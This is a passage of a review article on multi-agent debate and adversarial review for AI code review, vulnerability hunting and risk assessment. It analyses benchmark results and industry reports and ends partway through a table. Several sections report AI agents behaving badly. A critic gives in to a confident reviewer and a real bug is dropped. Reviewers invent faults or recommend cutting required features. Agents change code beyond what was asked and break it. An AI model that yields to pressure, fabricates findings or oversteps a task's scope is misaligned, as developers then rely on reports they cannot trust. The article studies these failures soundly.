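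The researchers built the method by starting with a single agent and adding one feature at a time. The strongest method they compared it with was MARS, in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent combines their verdicts. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how many tasks each method solved on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real Python projects. On both, a task counts as solved if the code passes hidden tests.

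| Method | Agents | LiveCodeBench (of 105) | Hard LiveCodeBench tasks (of 57) | SWE-bench Verified (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 81 (77%) | 35 | 358 (71.6%) |
| One agent criticising its own code | 1 | 81 (77%) | 35 | not tested |
| One separate reviewer | 2 | 81 (77%) | 36 | not tested |
| Two separate reviewers | 3 | 79 (75%) | 34 | not tested |
| MARS | 5 | 86 (82%) | 39 | 363 (72.6%) |
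| Adversarial Review | 3 | 91 (87%) | 43 | 376 (75.2%) |

One passage in the paper gives MARS's score on LiveCodeBench as 85%, but the paper's table lists 82%. The gain that passage reports over the simpler methods matches the 82%.

Adversarial Review solved ten more LiveCodeBench tasks than a single agent, eight of them hard. Both methods attempted the same tasks, so the reliability of this lead depends on how many tasks each solved that the other did not, which can't be worked out from the totals. If Adversarial Review alone solved 15 tasks and the single agent alone solved five, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If the counts were 16 and six, the probability would be just over 5%.

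Adversarial Review solved only five more tasks than MARS. Even if it solved every task that MARS solved plus those five, chance would produce such a one-sided result one time in 16. The LiveCodeBench results therefore can't establish that three interacting agents beat five that don't interact. Adversarial Review was also the last of six designs that Qiu and Gill tried on these tasks, so they had some opportunity to favour a design that happened to suit the tasks.

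On SWE-bench Verified, the review loop solved 18 more tasks than a single agent. That difference would be statistically significant by the usual test only if the loop spoiled fewer than about 30 repairs that the single agent got right. The setting was also looser, because Qiu and Gill gave the protocol to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a page of written instructions, and the main agent decided when to call the reviewer and critic. The gain suggests that the protocol can work without software enforcing every step, but it doesn't show how closely the agent followed it.

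### What the same tokens could have bought

Adversarial Review used about 4.5 times as many tokens as a single agent on SWE-bench Verified, enough for four independent repair attempts. Qiu and Gill did not compare it with such attempts. This is a serious gap, because Ferreira and colleagues found that debate's advantage on short questions disappeared when it was compared with independent samples.

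Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, ran a comparison of this kind on 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. They capped the budget at two dollars or 50 model calls per problem. One method used the budget for separate attempts of one call each, another gave it to a single agent that could run and debug its code, and a third divided it among three such agents. Separate attempts solved the most problems at every budget.

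To compare methods on one problem, Dong and Shigida use the quantity

$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{c}$$

where $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $c$ is its cost. The method with the highest value gives the best chance of at least one success for a large fixed budget. If a single attempt succeeds 30% of the time, four attempts include a success 76% of the time. A review loop that costs four times as much as one attempt must therefore succeed more than 76% of the time to be the better purchase.

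This comparison favours sampling because it assumes that someone can recognise the working program. In Dong and Shigida's experiment, the contest judge checked the programs, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed. A software project can use its existing tests to choose between repairs, but those tests may not cover the behaviour that a change adds. The agents in the experiment also worked alone, so the result is not direct evidence about reviewers and critics. It does show that Adversarial Review needs a stronger baseline than a single attempt.

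### A deeper repair and a needless one

The matplotlib bug, in which clearing a chart brought hidden labels back, is Qiu and Gill's best evidence that criticism can change how agents repair a bug. MARS failed in the same way as the single agent, with a 50-line patch that restored the tick settings after the clearing function had wiped them. Only Adversarial Review changed the function itself. A single agent might also have found that repair on another attempt, but the messages show the critic rejecting the superficial one.

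In a task from astropy, an astronomy library, the loop had the opposite effect. A user wanted to pass the `header_rows` option when writing a table in a particular text format. The single agent added the option in 24 lines and passed. During planning for Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately. The critic did not reject the question as outside the task. The main agent then wrote a new reading function and removed a setting that other code relied on, and its 32-line patch failed.

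A critic that checks only whether a concern is plausible will let this kind of addition through. Qiu and Gill suggest adding a critic that checks scope, but did not test one.

### False consensus and typed disagreement

Qiu and Gill tested the inner loop alone on SWE-PRBench, a set of 100 real pull requests (proposed code changes). A judge model, GPT-5.2, matched each method's comments with those of the human reviewers. Two separate reviewers had an F1 of 0.503, MARS 0.501 and a single reviewer 0.495. Adversarial Review scored lowest, at 0.457, although it had done best at writing code.

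In one of the failed reviews, the reviewer approved a change, and the critic pointed out a bug that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer answered with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic gave in, the two agents recorded agreement, and the final review omitted the bug. F1 for that pull request was 0.286. MARS, whose reviewers never talked to one another, reported the bug and scored 0.667.

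Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, meaning agreement that the evidence doesn't support. Hao and colleagues measured the same kind of conformity on quiz questions. To a developer who sees only the final review, two agents appear to have checked the change independently.

In another failed review, the agents agreed too readily on faults that weren't there. The reviewer reported one real bug and several tentative concerns, and the critic accepted them all and added another. The judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

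To prevent both failures, Qiu and Gill replaced the critic's choice between agreeing and disagreeing with three options.

| Critic's verdict | What the critic must provide | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Nothing further | Keep every reported fault |
| Disagreement with evidence | Code that contradicts a reported fault | Revise the fault in light of that code |
| Disagreement without evidence | An objection that no code directly contradicts or proves | Cite code that confirms the fault and keep it, or cite code that refutes it and drop it |

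Under these rules, an agent can no longer end an argument just by replying confidently, and the labels record the outcome of each objection. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested, with the same number of agents. An obvious weakness is that the rules require a citation but no check that the cited line supports the claim.

Qiu and Gill report only average scores. If F1 had a standard deviation of 0.2 across the 100 pull requests, each average would have a standard error of 0.02. The rise of 0.076 would then probably be real, but the lead of 0.030 over two separate reviewers could easily be due to chance. Qiu and Gill also tested the new rules on the same pull requests whose failures they had studied to write them, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

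The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from requiring evidence and how much came from the exchange between the reviewer and critic, because only those two agents received the new rules. A single reviewer told to cite code for every fault might have improved just as much, with much less compute.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

The reviewer in Adversarial Review doesn't see the conversation in which the main agent wrote the code. On LiveCodeBench, an agent with one separate reviewer solved 81 tasks, the same number as an agent criticising its own code. The two tied even though separation could help by itself, since an agent that has just explained why its program works may be slow to find the error.

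*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the effect of separation directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions.

| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, work only | 28.6% |
| Original session | 27.1% |
| New session, work and original request | 23.8% |
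| Original session, second review | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new session was clearly better than reviewing a second time in the original session, but not significantly better than reviewing there only once. The first version of Song's paper claimed a significant advantage over the single review. While rechecking the records, Song found that in one run of the original-session reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been unedited model output. Without that run, the advantage is no longer significant.

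The remaining result is also hard to interpret because the model reviewed in English in new sessions and in Korean in the original ones, while the scoring program searched for words from a Korean list of errors. Reviewing in English may have produced better reviews, or the program may have scored the English reviews too low. Separate context is easy to set up and may help, but this experiment gives little evidence that it is the main factor in review quality.

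### More rounds and more false alarms

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) used the same 30 pieces of work to test whether a conversation improves a review that begins in a new session. The reviewer wrote its findings and some questions, and a separate session playing the author answered them. A new reviewer then read the work and the exchange and wrote a second review. The software combined the findings from both reviews.

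| Procedure | Real errors found (of 5) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Second review sees the questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| Second review sees questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
| Second review sees neither | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

The F1 scores are higher than in the earlier study because Song used a more generous scoring program. The second review with questions and answers found about one more real error for every nine false alarms it added. Song attributes this to pressure to report something new after the first reviewer has found the easier faults. In an early trial, reviewers also began criticising the author's answers instead of the work. An instruction not to do this reduced false alarms only from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece of work.

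However, the scoring exaggerates the damage because it lowered precision when both reviews found the same error. Without this penalty, the gap in F1 between one review and the question-and-answer version would shrink from about 0.07 to 0.04. Two combined reviews will usually contain more false alarms than one, whether or not the reviewers communicate.

Looking for agreement between separate reviews worked better than the question-and-answer version. When Song kept only findings that at least two of three reviews shared, F1 was 0.393, compared with 0.303 for question-and-answer. This voting method took three model calls, while the question-and-answer version took at least four. Using it on ordinary code would require software that can reliably tell when two differently worded findings describe the same fault.

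Running the reviewer again can remove some false alarms without any discussion. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, 28 of 167 rejections of correct programs became acceptances when the reviewer was sampled a second time. A study that credits a critic with removing false alarms therefore needs a control in which the reviewer runs again without the critic.

### A second model

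In October 2026, Song returned to the 30 pieces of work to see whether a different model would find different errors (*When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026). One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, compared with 64 for two Claude reviews. The reviewers did not communicate, so the gain came entirely from combining their findings.

GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors in the cases where Song could compare it with two GPT-5.4 reviews, which found 76. The difference was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, had a lower F1 than Claude reviewing its own work. The language problem also remained, since 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English.

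These totals measure only recall, so they don't count the false alarms that a programmer would have to read after combining two reviews. The scoring program could also credit a finding that named the right line but described the wrong fault. The result still gives some reason to pair capable models from different developers, but no reason to make them debate.

### Test cases as objections

An agent can also support an objection by supplying an input that makes the other agent's program fail. *DebateCoder* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini in a debate built around such inputs. Each model writes a program, runs it on the examples in the problem statement and fixes any failures. It then studies the other model's program and writes an input intended to make it fail. The software runs both programs on the input, and each model uses the results to revise its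 own program.

In one of their examples, the agents had to write a program that finds the longest increasing sequence a player can build by taking numbers from either end of a list. In an ordinary debate, the agents argued about how fast their algorithms were and missed an error in how the program read its input. In the test-based debate, the list 2, 1, 1, 2 exposed the error.

These tests are weaker than a benchmark's hidden tests because they contain an input but no expected output. When the programs disagree, the models still have to work out which is right. If both programs make the same mistake, their outputs match and the test misses it. The tests work best when the programs have different faults, and DebateCoder did score lower when Claude debated a copy of itself.

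The table shows how many problems each method solved completely on APPS, a programming benchmark, with 100 problems at each level.

| Model and method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, one attempt | 45 | 42 | 33 |
| Claude, best method without debate | 57 | 55 | 39 |
| Claude, DebateCoder | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one attempt | 29 | 29 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini, best method without debate | 45 | 43 | 20 |
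| GPT-4o-mini, DebateCoder | 45 | 43 | 20 |

DebateCoder solved many more problems than a single attempt did, but it tied with the best non-debate method in five of six comparisons. That standard is demanding because the best non-debate method varied between comparisons, and no single one matched DebateCoder in all six. DebateCoder also passed a larger share of the individual tests in every comparison, and it solved more problems in three of four comparisons on a second benchmark.

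Chen and colleagues scored the programs after each stage, which helps separate the effect of running tests from the effect of debate. On introductory problems, Claude's programs passed 64.6% of the tests at first and 72.6% after Claude had fixed failures on the supplied examples. One round of debate raised this to 78.2%, and five more rounds added only 1.1 percentage points. Fixing those failures before the debate therefore produced more than half of Claude's gain and about a third of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, gained more from the debate, possibly because it could read a stronger model's program.

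The researchers also replaced the tests with written criticism, and performance fell. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that objecting with a test works better than objecting in words. DebateCoder also beat a method that selected from several independent programs, but Chen and colleagues did not state how many there were. DebateCoder used half of each problem's official tests to decide when to stop and whether to keep a revision, and a developer writing new code may not have such tests.

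The benefit of running code depends on the task. *Is Multi-Agent Debate (MAD) the Silver Bullet?* (Chun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied debate on translating programs between languages and on summarising what they do. Debate had mixed results compared with self-consistency and specialised methods. Software can check a translation by running both programs on the same inputs, but no comparable test can show whether a summary is clear or leaves out something important.

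### Instructions and additional agents

In *TriAdReview* (Zhou, Dai and Ling, 2026), two models reviewed work by DeepSeek v4 Pro, and another model settled disputes. Scores for code rose by 20.8% over the unreviewed version, but the whole procedure cost seven times as much. The main scorer was DeepSeek v4 Pro itself, which rated qualities such as novelty and clarity instead of checking whether the program worked. Across all five tasks, it found a 10.1% improvement. The other scorer, which had also served as a reviewer, found an improvement of only 2.7%, which was not statistically significant.

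The same procedure from Zhou and colleagues lowered the score for requirements analysis by 7.5%. The reviewer was told to challenge the design and propose removals, and it recommended cutting features that the task required. Song's reviewers, asked to look for new errors, produced longer lists of doubtful errors. In both experiments, the instructions seem to have influenced which errors the reviewers introduced.

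A larger test suggests that changing those instructions can be more worthwhile than adding agents. Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench from bugs that developers had found and fixed in real projects. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and tested whether a reviewer would list the bug among its five most important findings. Claude Opus 5, working alone, found 71.9% of the bugs in 1,000 open-source tasks.

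Yang and colleagues then tried having an agent improve an earlier review, merging several independent reviews, and sending sub-agents to investigate different questions. These multi-agent designs improved detection by up to 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost. A prompt that told one agent to explore more widely and then rank its findings improved detection by up to 5.8% at 1.10 times the cost.

None of these designs had reviewers argue with one another, so the experiment doesn't test debate. The measure also somewhat favours the new prompt. Most models reported fewer than five findings under the ordinary instructions, and filling the remaining places could raise their scores but not lower them, however many false alarms it added. Even so, any gain from debate should be compared with what a better prompt can achieve at little extra cost.

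Reviewers could also make more use of evidence outside the proposed change. Fewer than half of the bugs in the open-source tasks were visible in the changed lines alone. Finding the others required knowing the project, reading other files or running the program, yet Claude Opus 5 executed code in only 9.7% of its turns. A second reviewer that reads the same lines and runs nothing is unlikely to find many of these bugs, even in a long debate.

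## Reports from working code review and bug-hunting systems

Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in new code, so developers can't score a review system against one, as a benchmark does. Reports from working systems instead give how often maintainers accept a reported bug, how often developers act on a comment, and what a review costs. This evidence has some advantages over a benchmark, because nobody planted the bugs and the people who judge the findings are responsible for the code.

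The reports give weaker evidence about cause and effect. Almost none has a control group, and teams often change their models, prompts and tests during the months they describe. Most of the writers built or sell the system they describe, so they have a reason to emphasise its successes. Teams usually don't count a bug that every reviewer missed until it causes trouble.

### Agents told to disprove each finding

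False bug reports burden open-source maintainers. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) gives this example and describes a procedure for removing false findings before anyone reports them.

Agarwal worked alone for 31 days on seven targets, including encryption libraries, compilers and the C++ language standard. In the final procedure, three or more agents search different parts of a program, each with different background material, such as past vulnerabilities or a list of the most frequently edited code. Each agent must also explain why any candidate vulnerability it finds might not be real. The candidate then goes through four stages.

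| Stage | Support for the candidate | Checks on the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| A | One advocate | Two opponents that see only the claim |
| B | Two advocates, one with the full analysis and one starting fresh | Three opponents, which see the full analysis, a summary and only the claim |
| C | None | A test that tries to trigger the flaw, and a review of its severity rating |
| D | None | A critic from another model family, which sees a short summary |

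At stages A and B, the two sides work in parallel without replying to each other, and an orchestrating agent compares their arguments. A candidate passes stage A only if the advocate presents a plausible attack and neither opponent refutes it from the code. Agarwal withholds the advocate's reasoning from the opponents so that they won't adopt its framing, and cites Song's first result on reviewing in fresh sessions as support. That result weakened when Song later rechecked the records.

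The agents rejected about 135 of 171 candidates, or 79%. Stage A removed about 63% of them, and stage B about 42% of the rest. Those two rates account for about 134 rejections, which leaves almost none for the later stages, yet Agarwal credits the critic at stage D with about five. The figures for each stage are rough because Agarwal assigned the rejections to stages after the fact and the earliest campaigns predated the final procedure. In two later campaigns that used the final procedure, the agents rejected 25 of 30 candidates.

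A high rejection rate doesn't show that the procedure is accurate. Random rejection could also reach 79%, and the rate depends on how many candidates were false. In the work on the C++ standard, Agarwal confirmed about 20 of 23 candidates.

Acceptance by outsiders is better evidence. The campaign led to four CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities): two in libfuse, a library for building file systems, one in the colour-management library lcms2, and one in the encryption library OpenSSL. Maintainers also merged eight security-related fixes that have no CVE. Including at least one compliance problem, there were about 13 security results, compared with about 36 candidates that survived the four stages. Outsiders had apparently not yet accepted most of the survivors. Agarwal's total of "36+" outcomes is a separate count that includes faults in compilers and the C++ standard.

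The model subscription cost about $250, excluding Agarwal's labour. Agarwal did considerable work choosing the targets, writing new rules after failures and reversing wrong rejections. The agents discovered no vulnerability on their own. The choice of target may have mattered more than the procedure, since about 15 agents produced two CVEs in libfuse, while more than 80 produced none in Chrome. The campaign shows that the whole arrangement can find real vulnerabilities with an expert in charge. It does not show which parts are necessary, because Agarwal did not remove stages one at a time to measure their effects.

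### When every reviewer agrees and is wrong

The first OpenSSL campaign used more than 80 agents and had no compulsory test. Ten agents assigned to check one finding, including a more capable model acting as arbiter, unanimously confirmed it. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker learn about an encrypted message by sending altered copies and watching how the software responded. An agent in a fresh session then compiled OpenSSL and ran a short test. The responses that should have differed were identical, so the flaw did not exist. (Agarwal elsewhere attributes the error to all of the more than 80 agents, but the fuller account describes ten dedicated reviewers.)

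The ten reviewers had all assumed something that is true of the original message but not of altered copies. Because they shared this assumption, their ten votes provided little more evidence than one, and an eleventh reviewer of the same kind would probably have agreed with them.

Agarwal responded by making the test at stage C compulsory, but a test can also be wrong. In the campaign on wolfSSL, another encryption library, a test program detected traces of its own calculation and reported them as a leak from the library, confirming a flaw that didn't exist. Agarwal added a rule that a test must measure the target's behaviour, not the test program's.

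The opposite error occurred in lcms2. The agents unanimously rejected a real flaw because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file, too large for an attacker to plausibly deliver. Another agent, told to look for a smaller trigger, found one under five kilobytes, and the flaw became one of the four CVEs. Agarwal credits the reversal to this agent in one passage and to a human override in another. Both accounts can be true, because the procedure could not automatically reopen a rejected candidate and relied on a person to do it.

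A procedure that lets any opponent reject a candidate can discard many real flaws. Suppose each opponent wrongly refutes a real flaw 10% of the time, independently of the others. With two opponents at stage A, 81% of real flaws would survive that stage. If the same rule applied to the three opponents at stage B, 59% would survive both stages. Agarwal did not measure how many real flaws the agents rejected, and the rejected lcms2 flaw is known only because someone reopened it.

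The OpenSSL case suggests that agreement among agents reasoning from the same text cannot replace running the program. Agarwal concludes more broadly that unanimity should not raise confidence by itself. A few failures aren't enough to support that, because they don't show how often unanimous reviewers were right. In Hao and colleagues' experiment on quiz questions, unanimity among separate first answers was a good sign that the answer was correct.

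### Anthropic's reviewers and verifiers

In March 2026, Anthropic released a preview of a code review product modelled on the one it used internally. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a team of agents looks for bugs in parallel, checks the candidates to remove false alarms and ranks the rest by severity. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the product's documentation, adds that each agent looks for a different class of problem. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average. A person still has to decide whether to approve the changes.

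The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the system. More changes therefore got a close reading, but this doesn't show that fewer bugs reached users. Output per engineer had also grown by 200% in a year, so the code itself was changing. The agents found something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50.

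Anthropic also reported that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This figure reflects precision but not recall, the share of existing bugs that the agents found. If 991 of 1,000 findings were real, the agents would have found about 90% of the bugs in code with 1,100 bugs, but only about 20% in code with 5,000.

Even as a measure of false alarms, the figure is probably too favourable, because engineers can ignore a wrong comment without marking it as incorrect. Anthropic did not state how many findings the engineers had rated. If they rated only 5% of them, up to a fifth of the rated findings could have been wrong. A finding can also be correct and still waste time. Uber, which built its own review system, counts both invented problems and valid but unimportant ones as false positives. In Anthropic's product, a thumbs-down can mean that a finding was either wrong or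 noisy.

By October 2026, the team that develops Claude Code had made review part of a longer series of checks, described in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). Claude first runs the tests, and a separate agent reviews the change in a fresh context. Agents then hunt for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. Finally, a classifier decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one person or nobody. The team aims for most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author.

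From June to September, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share later reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would have risen by 20%. The lower share is still encouraging because it reflects what happened to the code after review. But developers can repair a bad change or switch off a feature without reverting anything, and bugs merged in September may not have surfaced yet. Osmani, Lunt and Wang describe tests, security reviews, gradual releases and other safeguards working together, so the improvement can't be credited to the agents' votes alone.

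### Acceptance rates and escaped defects

LinkedIn's review system, described in InfoQ's *AI Code Review at Scale* (2026), uses several reviewers built on different models. When several of them independently report the same problem, LinkedIn treats the agreement as strong evidence. If only one reports it, the system verifies the finding separately instead of discarding it. Filters then remove comments that are cosmetic, irrelevant or already dealt with. LinkedIn's developers open tens of thousands of pull requests a week across roughly 10,000 repositories, according to Chen's *High-Signal AI Code Review That Adapts to Your Codebase at Scale* (2026).

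LinkedIn compared 5,230 sampled comments on 1,727 pull requests with the merged code to see whether developers had used the suggestions. Developers had accepted 63.9% of them overall, with rates of 80% for logic errors, 58.1% for bug fixes and 40.6% for security fixes. The rate was 100% for concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, but InfoQ does not report how many there were.

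Acceptance is a stricter test than the absence of a complaint, because the code has to change, but it doesn't measure correctness. A developer may have made the same change because a human reviewer asked for it, or may have declined a valid suggestion that would take too long to carry out. Developers don't act on every human comment either. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) reports that at Atlassian, a project-management software company, 44.45% of human review comments led to code changes, compared with 38.70% of AI comments. These rates are useful for comparing human and AI comments within Atlassian, but not for comparing Atlassian with LinkedIn, which used a different method.

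An acceptance rate also leaves out missed bugs, because developers can only accept findings that were reported. Many organisations don't count missed bugs at all. LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said their organisations track no code review metrics. Kerner (2026) reported the results in November in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits from the impression that existing review is inadequate.

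In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but 58% said they understood the intent of such code but not every detail. Respondents disagreed about who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and software merges it. 48% chose the person who requested the change, and 14% chose the person who approved it.

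### Does a second model family catch what the first missed?

Having Claude review code that Claude wrote drew criticism as soon as Anthropic released its code review product. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* quotes a commenter who thought the practice fell below a minimum safety standard. The worry is that copies of a model make correlated errors, so several copies may vote for the same mistake.

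In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer who writes as paddo (2026) describes an everyday work routine in which Claude reviews a change, a second model (Codex, Grok or Gemini) reviews it, and Claude checks the second model's findings against the code. Over about five weeks, 51 second-model reviews followed a Claude review of the same change. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude accepted as real, and in 29 it found a serious one. Codex and Grok each separately found a bug that counted a refund twice after a payment request timed out.

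These figures suggest that a second model is worth trying, but they overstate how much Claude had missed, and paddo calls them "a signal, not a benchmark". The 51 reviews covered far fewer than 51 separate changes, and the 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes. A single large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. Some code also changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new. Claude judged about a quarter of the second models' findings to be wrong, but if it has a blind spot, it may have rejected some that were right.

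The logs also lack a second Claude review for comparison. Any additional review can find something new, especially since the first reviews ran at medium effort. In Song's experiment, a pair of reviews from different models had no significant advantage over two GPT reviews.

paddo's tests on past coding tasks are better evidence that some failures belong to a particular model. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one task in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol dropped the same instruction in all four of its runs at different effort settings, and Claude Sonnet never dropped it in 80. On another task, every model failed. These were tests of writing code, but a reviewer with the same blind spot would presumably miss the fault as well.

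Agarwal's campaign comes closer to a direct comparison. In libfuse, Codex found three bugs that the Claude agents had missed and that additional Claude agents also failed to find. It also found errors in three of the 19 fixes that the Claude agents had approved. Across all targets, the critic from another model family rejected about five candidates. That is under 4% of all rejections, but the critic saw only candidates that had passed the earlier checks. If about 41 candidates would have gone forward without it, the critic removed roughly one in eight.

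The counts are small, and Codex may have been better at these tasks for reasons other than its different training. Still, they suggest that a second model family is most useful for reviewing the few findings or fixes that have passed every other check. Reviewing so few adds little work, and the remaining errors are likely to be ones that models in the first family share.

### Separate checks and repeated rounds

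None of the main systems here relies on reviewers talking until they agree. Agarwal explicitly rules this out, the Claude Code team uses votes, and LinkedIn looks for agreement between reviewers that worked independently. *Refute-or-Promote* is adversarial because its agents have opposing tasks, not because they answer one another. These systems' successes are therefore evidence for searching widely and checking each finding, but provide little evidence about debate.

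Some developers have built systems that come closer to an exchange between agents. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review* describes one with 22 pairs of reviewer and developer agents, which its builder used on more than 500 pull requests. An exchange can also develop unplanned. When an agent fixes a reported fault, the reviewer runs again on the new code, and its next findings lead to more fixes.

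At Anthropic, one pull request went through more than 50 review rounds overnight. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) also mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that existed before the change. According to paddo, the team now stops the reviewer after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. paddo's own system had no round limit, and reviews of one pull request kept turning up new refund bugs. Many were real, but earlier fixes may have introduced some of them.

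Fixes can also break correct code. Imbue (2026), an AI company, ran a reviewer on 15 tasks that an agent had already solved. The reviewer raised issues on eight, six of which were requests for more tests. When another agent acted on the comments, most of the solutions still worked, but one broke because the agent changed more than the comment asked for. Qiu and Gill's astropy patch failed in much the same way.

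Limiting the number of rounds contains the cost of such loops, but it doesn't establish that the last version works. To check that, the Claude Code team has its agents run tests. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends three kinds. End-to-end tests exercise the whole program as a user would, property tests check a rule against many inputs, and differential tests compare the outputs of two versions or programs. Agarwal used differential tests on compilers, submitting 587 test programs and checking disagreements against the text of the C++ standard. Anyone can reproduce a disagreement between compilers, but one between reviewers may disappear when they run again.

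## Experiments on risk assessment and other judgement tasks

Risk ratings are harder to check than code, which developers can often test by running it. A bank waits years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and if it refuses the loan, it never learns whether it was right. Similarly, once engineers remove a hazard from a design, they can't observe how serious an accident it would have caused. Researchers therefore usually score an agent's rating by whether it matches an expert's, although experts often disagree with one another.

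### Accuracy, calibration and completeness

Accuracy is the share of ratings that match the reference. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match real frequencies. If an agent is well calibrated, about one in 20 of the loans to which it gives a 5% chance of default should default. Completeness is the share of the real hazards that an assessment lists. A system can be good at one and bad at another. If five of 100 patients develop a complication, an agent that gives every patient a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show a doctor which patients to watch.

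The Brier score measures how close probabilities come to what happened. If $p_i$ is the forecast for case $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, the score over $N$ cases is

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The score rewards calibration as well as the ability to tell risky cases from safe ones.

Completeness is the hardest of these to measure because nobody has a full list of hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) studied hazard analyses that language models wrote using STPA, an engineering method that links possible losses to hazards, unsafe actions and safety rules. In one analysis, all 15 hazards had at least one unsafe action, and all 156 unsafe actions had a safety rule. The software guaranteed most of these links by creating a slot for each combination, so full coverage does not show whether the analysis missed a hazard. Models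 from five vendors differed more than threefold in thoroughness.

None of this involved debate, and there seem to be no controlled tests of whether debate makes hazard lists more complete. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that a multi-agent system for stroke care omitted relevant content in 24.5% of cases on average, compared with 38.5% for a single model. This compares a whole framework with one model, so it can't isolate the effect of criticism.

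### A missing fact and added pressure

Suppose an agent estimates a 4% chance that a parts supplier will default on a loan. A critic points out that one customer provides 60% of the supplier's revenue and that its contract ends in March. Say that 30% of borrowers who default have a problem like this, compared with 5% of those who repay. The odds of default then rise sixfold, from 4:96 to 24:96, which raises the probability to 20%.

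The critic might instead find nothing new and write that the rating is complacent and that a prudent lender would assume more risk. If the critic would write this about any loan, the objection contains no information, and the rating should stay at 4%. An agent that moves to 10% in response worsens its expected Brier score from 0.0384 to 0.0420. In the first case, moving from 4% to 20% improves the expected score from 0.1856 to 0.1600.

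In both transcripts, the rating rises after an objection. Only the first objection names a contract that someone can look up. Someone should do so, because an invented contract would have raised the rating just as much.

### Credit reports

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Debate Improves Corporate Credit Reasoning in Financial AI*, tested debate on non-financial evidence about companies, such as management changes, certifications and the outlook for their industry. Three GPT-4o agents argued that a company's ability to repay was good, and three argued that it was at risk. The debate had ten steps, which included opening claims, cross-examination, rebuttals and closing statements, and another agent wrote a report presenting both sides. The baseline was a single agent that listed favourable and adverse signals.

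Five credit professionals rated the reports on three South Korean companies without knowing which system had written each one. On a five-point scale, the median ratings for explanation quality and practical usefulness were both 3 for the single agent and 4 for debate. The difference in trustworthiness was not statistically significant. The tests treat the 15 pairs of ratings as independent, although they come from only five people and three companies, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

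The debate reports discussed 19 topics across the three companies, compared with 24 for the single agent, but followed many of them through three levels of argument and reply. Lee and colleagues' index of reasoning adds up the levels, so a report scores higher if it contains rebuttals, whether or not they are sound.

Debate took 92 seconds per company, compared with 12 for the single agent. The experiment did not include a single agent that had the same budget as the debate and was instructed to answer its own objections. Neither system gave a probability of default, and the researchers had no repayment records. The experiment therefore measured how useful professionals found the reports, but did not test whether debate would lead to better lending decisions.

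### Emergency triage

A clinical experiment with a larger sample produced results unfavourable to debate. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on records from a children's hospital to predict the urgency level a nurse would assign. They tested it on 353 visits, first as a single agent and then as several agents with different roles, such as prioritising safety or following the guidelines strictly.

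| System | Disagreed with the nurse | Rated the case less urgent | Rated the case more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 25.9% | 13.4% | 12.5% |
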